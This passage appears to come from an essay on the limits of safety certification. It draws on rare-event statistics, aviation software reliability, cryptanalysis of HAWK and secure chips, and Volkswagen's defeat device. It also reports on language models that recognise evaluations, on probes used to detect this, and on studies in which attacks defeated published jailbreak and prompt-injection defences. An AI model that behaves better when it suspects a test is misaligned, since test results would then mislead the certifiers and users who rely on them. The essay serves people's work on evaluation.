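That sevenfold fall is due more to the starting belief than to the patients. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, a group of 167 patients would still have no reactions 78% of the time (0.9985¹⁶⁷), so the clean result is weak evidence that the new agent is safer. Winkler and colleagues chose a starting belief with only as much weight as data from 28 patients, so a small amount of new data changes it a lot. If it had the same average but the weight of 5,000 patients, the estimate would fall only to about 0.145%. A certifier who draws a confident conclusion from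 a small clean test is therefore relying mostly on prior belief, and should be able to justify that belief.

### Common harms and rare ones

Kaur separates the evidence from the prior belief with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses. One hypothesis is that the model has an elevated harm rate, and the other is that it has an acceptable rate, which Kaur usually sets at half the elevated one. For a clean result, the ratio is

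((1 − elevated rate) / (1 − acceptable rate))ⁿ

The updated odds that the model has the elevated rate are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. The table applies the formula to a test of 520 prompts with no failures, starting from even odds.

| Elevated rate | Acceptable rate | Chance of a clean result if elevated | Chance of a clean result if acceptable | Probability of the elevated rate after a clean result |
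|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 59.4% | 77.1% | 43.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 49.3% |

The same test gives strong evidence in the first row and almost none in the last. A model with a harm rate of 1% should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so passing without a failure would be surprising. A model with a rate of 0.01% would usually pass, and so would a better one. Choosing a stricter acceptable rate doesn't solve this problem. Even a perfect model would be only 1.7 times as likely to produce a clean result as a model with a harm rate of 0.1% (1 / 0.594).

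If a harm is ten times rarer, testers need about ten times as many prompts. To cut the odds of an elevated rate by a factor of ten, they need 458 prompts if that rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1% and 46,049 if it is 0.01%. The factor they need depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator starts from even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator should then want the odds cut by a factor of 100, which takes twice as many prompts.

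If tests are limited to 100,000 prompts, a result without failures cannot even halve the odds that a model has the elevated failure rate when that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends that certifiers stop asking for larger benchmarks and require other kinds of evidence. Nobody has good figures for how often models would give serious help with, say, a biological weapon, so it is unclear which harms are that rare.

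Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure, by a factor of 1.4 when the elevated rate is 1% and the test has 520 prompts. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is misleading. Testers would expect about five failures at that rate, so seeing only one also favours the safer hypothesis. For a clean result to outweigh a single failure that favours the riskier hypothesis, the elevated rate must be between about 0.13% and 0.27%. One confirmed failure also shows that the model can produce the harm, as Kaur acknowledges, while no number of clean results can show that it can't.

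### Telling safe systems from unsafe ones

The same formula applies to a red-team campaign, in which people try to make a model misbehave and adjust each attempt based on the last. How much an unsuccessful campaign shows depends on how often such campaigns succeed against unsafe models and how often they succeed against acceptable ones.

Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. An unsuccessful campaign is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one (0.9 / 0.1). To get equally strong evidence from a fixed list of prompts, with an elevated harm rate of 0.1%, testers would need about 4,400 prompts. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, an unsuccessful one is only 1.5 times as likely with an acceptable model (0.15 / 0.10). Five separate unsuccessful campaigns would give a factor of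 7.6 (1.5⁵), still less than the factor of 9 from one campaign in the first case. If the campaign would succeed against 90% of both, an unsuccessful one would not help distinguish acceptable models from unsafe ones.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a high success rate is a poor reason to trust a procedure. Red teams commonly report how often their attacks work, which would be 90% against unsafe models in all three examples. Measuring this rate properly means running the procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the result. The rate for acceptable models is harder to measure because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable.

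A campaign also counts as one trial, however many prompts the attackers send. Counting a hundred connected attempts as a hundred independent tests would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

### Related prompts

A fixed list of prompts can have the same problem. Benchmark makers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses the first version of a request will probably refuse the others for the same reason. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this, which is to divide the number of prompts by

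1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family, and ρ measures how closely results within a family agree, from 0 (no more than by chance) to 1 (completely). With 25 prompts per family and ρ at 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones, and the upper limit from the rule of three rises from 0.57% to about 2%. If ρ were 1, they would be worth about 21, and the limit would be about 14%. Kaur warns that this is an approximation and that a careful analysis would model the families directly, but either method makes the absence of failures weaker evidence.

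Repeated answers to the same prompt are related too. According to Kaur, Anthropic's 2023 report on its model Claude 2 stated that 4 of 328 prompts produced an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, and on one of those four prompts the model failed in only about half of its answers. Users receive answers one at a time, so they need the failure rate per answer, which can't be calculated from the published numbers.

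### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers faced these limits long before language models. A common requirement for critical systems in airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. A requirement this strict is reasonable for a large fleet. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates that a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

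The rule of three requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, a rate of no more than one failure per billion hours. A thousand copies running day and night would take more than 340 years to accumulate those hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a requirement ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. A single unit that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing.

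Littlewood and Strigini reach much the same limit from prior beliefs. If somebody who begins with no opinion about a program watches it run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. For an even chance of a billion more hours, an observer would have to watch it run without failure for a billion. An observer who started with more confidence in the system would need less time, but if the test lasts only 1,000 hours and the target is a million, the observer has to believe almost from the start that the system will meet the target.

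Engineers also fix the faults they find, but reaching the required reliability this way can take far too long. Butler and Finelli projected how one program's reliability would improve, using data from an experiment in which its failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as researchers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. The bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later one takes longer to find and fixing it makes less difference. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

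Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that at least two versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Some inputs are probably hard for everyone to handle correctly, so separate teams make mistakes on the same ones.

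Testing cannot establish independence at the required level either. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and that two of them fail together once in 10 million. Testers could run the system for 100 years and still have a 92% chance of seeing no shared failure. If they then assumed independence, their estimate of the system's failure rate would be more than 300 times too low.

### Where testing can go further

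These limits depend on the system. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and a computer can test ten a second, showing ultra-high reliability would take about 1.3 years. Such fast testing does not help with flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second, but it could help with equipment that rarely has to act. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

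In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their paper after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini accept that much faster computers now let engineers simulate far more testing. They say the main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. They also object to readers who credit them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had meant to show how much evidence each claim needs, and to let readers judge whether they could gather it.

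Analysing a program's code can also reduce the number of test runs needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) gives the example of a monitor that can fail only when its input is 50 or more, which happens in about 0.6% of cases. The paper's tool proves that the program handles all smaller inputs correctly, then samples only from the rest, where each run is about 176 times as informative. In the paper's experiments, this method needed up to about a hundred times fewer runs than ordinary sampling. The tool works on programs with whole-number inputs and branches it can analyse, so it would be hard to apply to a large language model. Even a hundredfold reduction would leave 30 million of the 3 billion hours.

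### What aviation relies on instead

Aviation relies heavily on design to handle hardware failures. FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), a guide to the American rules, told designers to assume that any single part might fail during a flight, however unlikely that was, and to ensure that the aircraft could still fly and land safely. If a second pump can take over, nobody has to show that the first will run for a billion hours. A second copy of a program doesn't protect against a programming error, because it contains the same error.

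For development errors, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, translates the objective "extremely improbable" into a level of confidence in how the developers worked. Its guidance on airborne software, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, refers developers to industry documents that cover planning, development, verification, quality assurance and version tracking but do not set a maximum probability of software errors. Littlewood and Strigini quote an edition of the standard, according to which the available methods for estimating this probability "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" to the level required.

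Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320. According to *Design for Validation*, its head of avionics admitted that there were limits to what the authority could establish about the aircraft's software "to a fully verifiable level".

Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators required a very low failure rate but, because nobody could demonstrate it, accepted a different and insufficient kind of evidence. Good working methods surely help, but hardly anyone has measured how much. Suppose all ten products made with a method met the requirement. For someone who began with no opinion about the method, the chance that the next product will also meet it is (n + 1) / (n + 2), where n is the number of successes so far. With ten successes, that is 11/12, or about 92%, which is far too low for a system that could crash an airliner. Even that figure is optimistic, because it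 assumes that the eleventh project resembles the first ten and that somebody knows all ten succeeded.

In 2011 they found little improvement. Engineers who applied IEC 61508, a widely used industrial safety standard, still disagreed about what following its recommended practices showed about a system's reliability. No one was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" about a program turned out to be false.

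The aviation approach has a reasonable defence, since some very reliable products contain complex software. American telephone switches, for example, reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large failure in 1990, although the evidence for this came from running many copies after people already depended on them. Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect also think that putting numbers on design faults wastes money and encourages self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that choosing between two sets of working practices already involves judging which will lead to fewer accidents, so the choice relies on numbers even if nobody writes them down. That seems right, but the numbers are still hard to find.

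They also suggest that people have been using evidence about working methods to support the wrong claim. Good practice aims to remove every fault, so it is better evidence that a program has no faults than that it fails at some particular low rate. Engineers might have good reason to be confident that a shutdown system with a few lines of code has no faults, but it is hard to imagine anyone making that claim for a language model.

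The remaining option is to rely less on the software. In the early 1990s, draft British nuclear guidance told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, supporting that figure with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 realistic demands without a failure, which is feasible to test. Separate safety mechanisms must then provide the rest of the protection. Requirements for whole systems still became stricter. By 2011, the protection system of a proposed British reactor was required to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for the Sizewell B plant twenty years earlier.

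## Protection rated by the best attack known

Engineers can try to estimate how often a reactor's shutdown system will fail by accident, but an attacker looks for the one input that causes a failure and then uses it every time. A lock that opens to one wrong key in a billion gives no protection against a thief who has cut that key. Where adversaries matter, assessors therefore estimate how much work an attack would take. They start from the known attack that requires the least work, so the search condition depends on who looked for attacks and how hard they tried.

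### Security levels

Cryptographers measure an attacker's work in bits. A scheme has n bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ operations, so each lost bit halves the work. Suppose researchers rate a scheme at 64 bits because the best known attack takes 2⁶⁴ operations, and someone then finds an attack that takes 2³⁸. The new attack reduces the work by a factor of 2²⁶, or about 67 million. A computer doing a billion operations a second would need about 585 years for the first attack and under five minutes for the second.

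A security level is an upper limit on a scheme's strength. A known attack proves that breaking the scheme takes no more than a certain amount of work, but for almost every scheme in practical use, nobody has proved that it takes at least that much. In the example, the scheme never had more than 38 bits of security, even when everyone believed it had 64. Apart from corrections to the estimates, further research can only lower a rating.

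Many schemes come with a security proof, but the proof usually shows only that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve some mathematical problem. Cryptographers believe the problem is hard because good mathematicians have tried to solve it efficiently and failed. A proof helps by giving them a more clearly defined problem to work on, but the rating still depends on their failure to find an attack.

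### HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Its designers entered it in a competition held by NIST, the US standards body, for signatures that quantum computers could not forge. HAWK was not a certified standard, so it protected nobody's data, but it was a strong candidate with compact keys and fast signing. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), a set of workshop slides, notes that many people saw it as the successor to Falcon, a related scheme that NIST was already standardising.

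HAWK uses a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Its lattice is the simplest one, made up of all points with whole-number coordinates. The public key gives the lengths of a set of arrows that generate the grid, and the angles between those arrows. The private key gives the arrows' position relative to the grid's axes. Anyone who could work out the axes from the public key could forge signatures.

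A symmetry is a way of moving the grid exactly onto itself, for example by swapping two axes. The grid has an enormous number of symmetries, but only a few are easy to calculate from the public key alone. In 2024 researchers found an easy one that HAWK's designers had overlooked. It broke the mathematical problem behind the scheme's security proof, and the designers had to redefine the problem. *HAWK*, a 2025 paper by van Gent and Pulles, argues that the proof gave little support anyway, because at the proposed key sizes it linked the scheme's security to a version of the problem that is trivial to solve. Larger keys would have avoided this but made the scheme less compact.

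The same paper showed that an attacker who had one more symmetry could search for the private key in half as many dimensions, which would roughly halve the bits of security. Van Gent and Pulles took this as evidence that such symmetries are hard to find, since otherwise HAWK would be easy to break. They added that the problem behind HAWK might just as well be easier than people assumed. Their first conclusion depended on nobody having broken HAWK yet.

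Pulles (2025) presented this result in *Hawk* at NIST's conference that September. In May 2026, after two years and two rounds of expert review, HAWK reached the third round as the only lattice scheme left in the competition.

By then, or very soon after, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic had found a symmetry of the dangerous kind. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview did most of the work, in about 60 hours and for roughly $100,000, and that the researcher was not a lattice expert. The company told HAWK's designers in June and published the attack on 28 July 2026. The designers confirmed it and withdrew HAWK the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

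Straznickas and Weis (2026) explain the attack in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. HAWK's coordinates come from a number system with three mirror-like symmetries, and earlier attacks on problems of this type had used one of them. The new attack uses another to build a second lattice from the public key alone. This lattice has half as many dimensions as HAWK's, and one of its shortest vectors gives the missing symmetry of the original grid. The attacker can then recover the private key from this symmetry by the method van Gent and Pulles had described.

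| Version | Work before the attack | Work after the attack | Reduction in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | 4.4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | about 8 × 10³¹ times |

Cryptographers have several ways of counting operations, and the first row may use a different one from the others. HAWK-256 is a small challenge version that the designers published for people to attack. The researchers recovered its private keys in a few hours on one server. The larger versions, meant for real use, would still have been safe in practice, since a machine doing a billion billion operations a second would need about ten million years to break HAWK-512.

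The attack lowers the bits of security in the table by between 28% and 41%. Anthropic describes it as cutting HAWK's key strength in half, which is roughly true of the number of dimensions in the hardest step. Doubling the key size would restore the old security level, but HAWK would then lose much of the efficiency that made it attractive.

### Whether HAWK's review worked

Anthropic calls the episode cryptography research "working as intended", and there is a good case for this. NIST publishes candidates so that outsiders can break them before anyone depends on them. In its earlier competition, researchers broke a candidate called SIKE in an hour on a laptop. NIST's report on the second round had asked for more analysis of the problem that failed. HAWK's competition also had years to run. Mattsson (2026), in *High‑level comments on additional signature schemes*, expected no final standards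 until around 2030 and had already listed HAWK's immaturity and unusual assumption as disadvantages.

However, for about a year before anyone reported the attack, reviewers had most of what they needed to find it. Van Gent and Pulles had shown what finding another symmetry would achieve, and there were only three obvious places to look in the number system. Other researchers were finding weaknesses at about the same time. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team, also helped by an AI model, attacked HAWK by a different mathematical route. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) refutes a different claim in the specification, about attackers who register keys they chose themselves. The main attack looks easier in hindsight than it was, but two teams reached the weakness by different routes, so it was probably not very well hidden.

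The competition prevented harm, because HAWK never became a standard. But if NIST had stopped after the second round, people would have relied on a rating of 150 bits for a scheme that had at most 108. Two years without a successful attack, like an unsuccessful red-team campaign, is evidence of security whose strength depends on how often such efforts succeed against weak systems. Nobody had measured that for reviews like HAWK's. It is also unclear whether reviewers would have found the symmetry by 2030 without a new tool.

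Designers can leave a margin for undiscovered attacks. AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, scrambles each block of data in 10 rounds when it uses a 128-bit key. Along with the HAWK attack, Anthropic published an attack on a 7-round version of AES. This attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one of the same type, but the attacker would still have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, and the real cipher has three more rounds. HAWK's designers had less room for a margin because larger keys would have made the scheme less competitive.

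### Certified security chips

A scheme can have sound mathematics and still leak its keys through a faulty implementation. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) points out that security failures often come from software problems that are not visible in the specification. Certifiers of security chips look for such problems, but in 2024 NinjaLab, a small French company, announced one that certifiers had missed for more than a decade.

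The fault was in secure elements, small chips that store secret keys in passports, bank cards and login tokens. The keys are supposed to stay secret even from someone who has the chip. Accredited laboratories examine the chips under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, and grade their resistance to attack on a scale from 1 to 5.

Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, studied chips made by Infineon, one of the largest manufacturers. To sign a message, such a chip picks a new random number k and combines it with the private key d. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can calculate the private key:

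d = r⁻¹ × (ks − h) mod N

Here r and s make up the signature, h is a digest of the message, and N is a fixed public number. To sign a message, the chip calculates the inverse of k. The time this took depended on the number being inverted, and a probe near the chip could measure that time from the chip's electromagnetic signals. Infineon had multiplied k by another random number to disguise it, but that number was too small to hide k.

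Roche recovered a key from a YubiKey 5Ci, a widely used login token. The attack takes a few minutes with the opened device and then about a day of calculation. Roche thinks equipment costing about €10,000 would be enough, though he used a more expensive oscilloscope. To get into a victim's account, an attacker would often need the password too.

Roche estimates that the fault existed for more than 14 years. Between 2010 and 2024, the affected chips went through about 80 certification evaluations and just under 30 smaller updates to existing certificates. He writes in his detailed account that laboratories evaluated one type of chip, the TPMs that help computers start securely, at level 4. He therefore slightly overstates the case in his summary, where he describes all 80 evaluations as level 5, the highest. For the oldest affected family he lists 42 certificates, 15 of them for TPMs, which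 leaves 27 at level 5 in that family alone.

The attack requires physical access, but a secure element is supposed to resist a skilled attacker who has that access. The certificates therefore overstated protection against the kind of attacker that the evaluations are about. The overstatement matters much less for most owners of login tokens, who use them mainly against phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away their login details. Roche advises these owners to keep using their tokens.

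The evaluators had a large advantage over Roche because they could read the source code, while he had to work out from the chip's signals what the program was doing. But the 80 evaluations of related chips with the same fault were not independent searches, much as 25 versions of one prompt are not independent tests. Roche also quotes a 2020 paper that described the method Infineon used to calculate the inverse as "considered safe in this context" because nobody had published an attack on it. An evaluator who shared that view would probably have spent the time on something else.

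Persistence also seems to have mattered. The project lasted two years, with long pauses. Roche declared it closed in the summer of 2023 but returned to it early in 2024. He first looked for a weakness in another part of the calculation and found none. He made progress by practising on a cheap programmable card that had a similar chip and let him choose the private key. A laboratory with an evaluation to finish may not have time for this kind of search.

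Infineon had tested a fix by July 2024. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, had switched to its own cryptographic software in May, but owners could not update their existing keys. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, some products certified by Germany's information security office apparently had the same fault and needed updated software and new certificates.

### The lattice results of November 2026

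On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four more papers on lattice cryptography, with results that unreleased Claude models had helped to find. One paper concerns ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which is for signatures. Unlike HAWK, both are finished standards. NIST published them in 2024, and organisations around the world are adopting them to prepare for quantum computers.

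The paper describes a quantum algorithm that solves some of the mathematical problems behind the two standards faster than earlier methods, once the problems are large enough. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that at real key sizes the method is "still dramatically slower" than existing ones. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 researchers, agreed. It estimated that an attack on real keys would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

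An attack can be faster in theory, for large enough keys, but useless at the sizes used in practice. As an invented example, suppose that for keys of size n, the old attack takes 2 to the power 0.3n operations and the new one takes 2 to the power 20√n. The new attack is far faster when n is 10,000, taking 2²⁰⁰⁰ operations against 2³⁰⁰⁰, but far slower when n is 1,000, taking about 2⁶³² against 2³⁰⁰. A security level is based on the fastest known attack at the key size in use, so the rating for keys of size 1,000 would stay at 300 bits.

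HAWK's rating fell because the new attack required less computation than earlier attacks at every proposed size. The ratings of ML-KEM and ML-DSA did not fall, so the November results do not show that those ratings are overstated. But the results lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in structured lattices, which have an extra algebraic pattern that makes both standards efficient. The other three papers raised its confidence in lattices without that pattern.

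Mert Mumtaz, the head of a cryptocurrency infrastructure company, called the release a "nothingburger". That fairly describes today's ratings, but people who need their data to stay secret for thirty years also care about how the ratings may change. The review group's main concern, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, is that if engineers scaled the standards up in a certain way, security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. Larger keys, the usual answer to a better attack, might therefore help less than expected.

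It is uncertain how soon this could matter. The group expects researchers to improve the attack in the near future, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. In the same report, Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at KU Leuven, says the attack would need many more surprising breakthroughs to become a real threat.

The group still recommends moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older methods with far fewer resources. It also advises organisations to choose the highest security level they can support, to combine schemes that rely on different mathematics, and to build systems that let them replace a scheme quickly. An attacker then must break two unrelated schemes, and a fall in one rating is less of an emergency. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, welcomed the attempt to break the standards. He told NPR, in *Anthropic has found a theoretical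 way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), that only attacks with the best available tools would make people trust cryptography more.

### Defences for machine learning systems

Cryptographers generally publish a scheme and let others attack it for years before recommending it. Researchers who invent a defence for a machine learning system more often test it themselves and publish it with the result. Others can then study how the defence works and design an attack for it, as researchers did in 2018 and again in 2025 with whole groups of published defences.

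In the 2018 study, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences meant to stop attackers from fooling image classifiers with slightly altered pictures. A leading conference had accepted all nine that year, and none came with a mathematical guarantee. The researchers defeated six completely and one partly, using only the kinds of access that the inventors had said their defences could withstand. Their attacks did not invalidate the claims made for the other two.

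The 2025 study, by Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 defences for language models. Some were supposed to stop users from getting forbidden answers, and others to stop hidden instructions in a document from taking control of the model. Most of the defences' inventors had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The study's attacks got past all 12 and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

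The 2018 researchers took every defence at the conference that met their criteria, so seven out of nine is a fair measure of how that year's work held up. The 12 defences in 2025 were a selection, so the result does not show that every defence would fail. The attackers in both studies were experts with plenty of time, but a defence they could break may still stop someone who copies an old attack from the internet.

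The inventors' results may well have been accurate for the attacks they tried. But a success rate near zero does not show how much work a better attack would take, which is what a security level is meant to estimate. HAWK-512 still had a rating of 108 bits after the best known attack on it improved, and people could judge whether that was enough. People who relied on one of the 12 defences had no comparable figure before or after the new attacks.

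## Systems that behave differently when they are tested

Constancy, the last of the five conditions, requires a system to behave the same way in use as it does during a test. A defence that fails against a stronger attack can still meet this condition, because the defence itself has not changed. A manufacturer can tune a product to a known test, or build it to detect the test and switch to better behaviour. Some AI systems now also infer that they are being tested, although nobody built them to do so. There are well-documented cases of tuning and detection in cars.

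### Cars tuned to the European fuel test

Until 2017 the EU measured the fuel use of new cars on the New European Driving Cycle. The car was placed on rollers in a laboratory, and a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds for just under 20 minutes. The pattern was gentle, with the car taking 26 seconds to reach 50 km/h and standing still for nearly a quarter of the time.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, compared official fuel consumption figures with records that drivers and leasing companies had kept for about 1.3 million cars. Cars sold in 2001 used about 8% more fuel on the road than in the laboratory, and cars sold in 2017 used about 39% more. Over the same years, the official average for carbon dioxide fell by 30%, from about 170 grams per kilometre to 119. Adjusted for the gap, the average fell by only 10%, from about 184 to 165.

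A steady gap of 8% would have done little harm, because buyers and governments could have allowed for it. The gap grew because taxes and EU emission limits depended on the official figure, and loose test rules let manufacturers lower it, mostly by legal means. They could charge the battery fully beforehand, leave the air conditioning off and use a carefully prepared car to measure air and rolling resistance. They could then declare a figure up to 4% below the measured one. They also fitted technology that suited the test cycle, such as systems that switch the engine off when the car stops.

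Such a car technically satisfies constancy, because it would use about as little fuel on a warm road as in the laboratory if it were prepared the same way and driven just as gently. The use condition failed because the test no longer resembled real driving. A more realistic test can partly fix this. The EU's current test is longer and faster, but petrol cars registered in 2021 still used about 24% more fuel than their official consumption, and diesels about 18% more, according to European Commission data from the cars' fuel meters.

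### Volkswagen's defeat software

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of three diesel cars on American roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation had commissioned the work and expected clean results, which it hoped would persuade European regulators that diesels could meet strict limits in real driving. The researchers put portable instruments in the cars and drove them on city, motorway and mountain routes in California. They also drove one, a Volkswagen Passat, nearly 4,000 km to Seattle and back.

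The American limit for nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help to form smog, was 0.043 grams per kilometre. On the test routes, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had met it when California's air regulator tested them on rollers. The third car, a BMW X5, generally stayed within the limit except on hilly rural roads. Its results showed that a diesel could comply, and made it hard to blame the instruments or the routes for the Volkswagens' high emissions.

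The team published its results in May 2014 without explaining them. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them, but the regulator tested repaired cars and still found too much nitrogen oxide. In September 2015 the company admitted that its software detected tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software detected them from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. During a test on rollers, for example, the wheels turn but nobody steers. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emission controls fully. At other times it reduced them, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit. Volkswagen had sold about 480,000 such cars in the United States and 11 million worldwide.

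The same car's emissions at the same speed really did change depending on whether the software had detected a test. This was fraud, although the laboratories had done their work honestly.

Tuning a system to test conditions can be hard to distinguish from making it detect a test, because the two can have nearly the same effect. After the scandal, Volkswagen installed new software in Europe that fully cleaned the exhaust only between 15 and 33 °C. Official tests took place between 20 and 30 °C, so the software could clean the exhaust fully during tests without recognising them. Much of Europe is colder than 15 °C for much of the year. Manufacturers argued that such limits protected the engine. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software of this kind is a defeat device, which the law allows only in narrow circumstances.

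### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

An inspector with the source code could, in principle, find Volkswagen's switch, but if a language model recognises tests, it does so with general abilities it acquired in training rather than a specific line of code. Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition, stated or internal, that it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists some of the cues: inconsistent replies from simulated tools, synthetic data, and obstacles that look deliberately placed. The company adds that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial.

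Developers usually measure awareness of testing from what the model writes. Many models produce written reasoning before they answer, and a second model searches it for remarks about being in a test. This gives only a lower limit, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers can also ask the model after the task whether it was a test. The two methods can show opposite trends. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time, but spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that awareness was falling. Asking can also mislead, because the question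 may prompt a thought that the model did not have during the task.

Researchers might avoid both problems by measuring activity inside the network. They can use a probe, a simple formula that scores a prompt from the network's internal activity and is fitted so that test prompts score higher than everyday ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the best probe for each of six models ranked a test prompt above an everyday one more than 70% of the time, where chance would be 50%. But the two kinds of prompt differ in many ways, so a probe could sort them by style or subject even if the model had not recognised that it was being tested.

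To check this, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of AI systems that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are in a test. Further training removed mentions of tests and the sign from the model's reasoning. The researchers could then use the sign as a label for each prompt. They tried ten probes and two other ways of reading the network's activity, and none detected the label reliably.

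Without being told it was being tested, the model added the sign to nearly every answer on a well-known multiple-choice exam, but to no more than a fifth of its answers on any of the safety benchmarks. The result is discouraging but somewhat narrow, because it is stronger evidence that the model can recognise exam questions than that it can recognise a staged temptation to misbehave.

### How often current models suspect a test

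In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as people intend. This is one of the highest figures so far. In Anthropic's own tests, the model and its more restricted twin, Fable 5.2, expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in the real world harder to predict. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also describes more signs of test awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

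A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and if it raised the possibility everywhere, that would not make it behave differently in tests. The contrast with ordinary use matters more. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found reasoning about oversight in 62% to 76% of samples from alignment tests and in 0.12% of real traffic, a more than 500-fold difference. A later OpenAI study compared a safety test with similar situations from real programming work. The six models in that study wrote that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

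Some models fairly often suspect a test when there is none. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that suspicion caused by the task itself is less of a problem than suspicion caused by the artificial setting, because the same task would also cause suspicion in real use.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no suspicion of being tested in the written reasoning of most open-weight (publicly downloadable) models it studied. This is only mildly reassuring, given what happened with Opus 4.6.

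### From recognition to overstatement

A model's test results, and any certificate based on them, will overstate how safe it is if the model recognises most tests, seldom thinks it is being tested during ordinary use, and behaves better when it thinks it is being tested.

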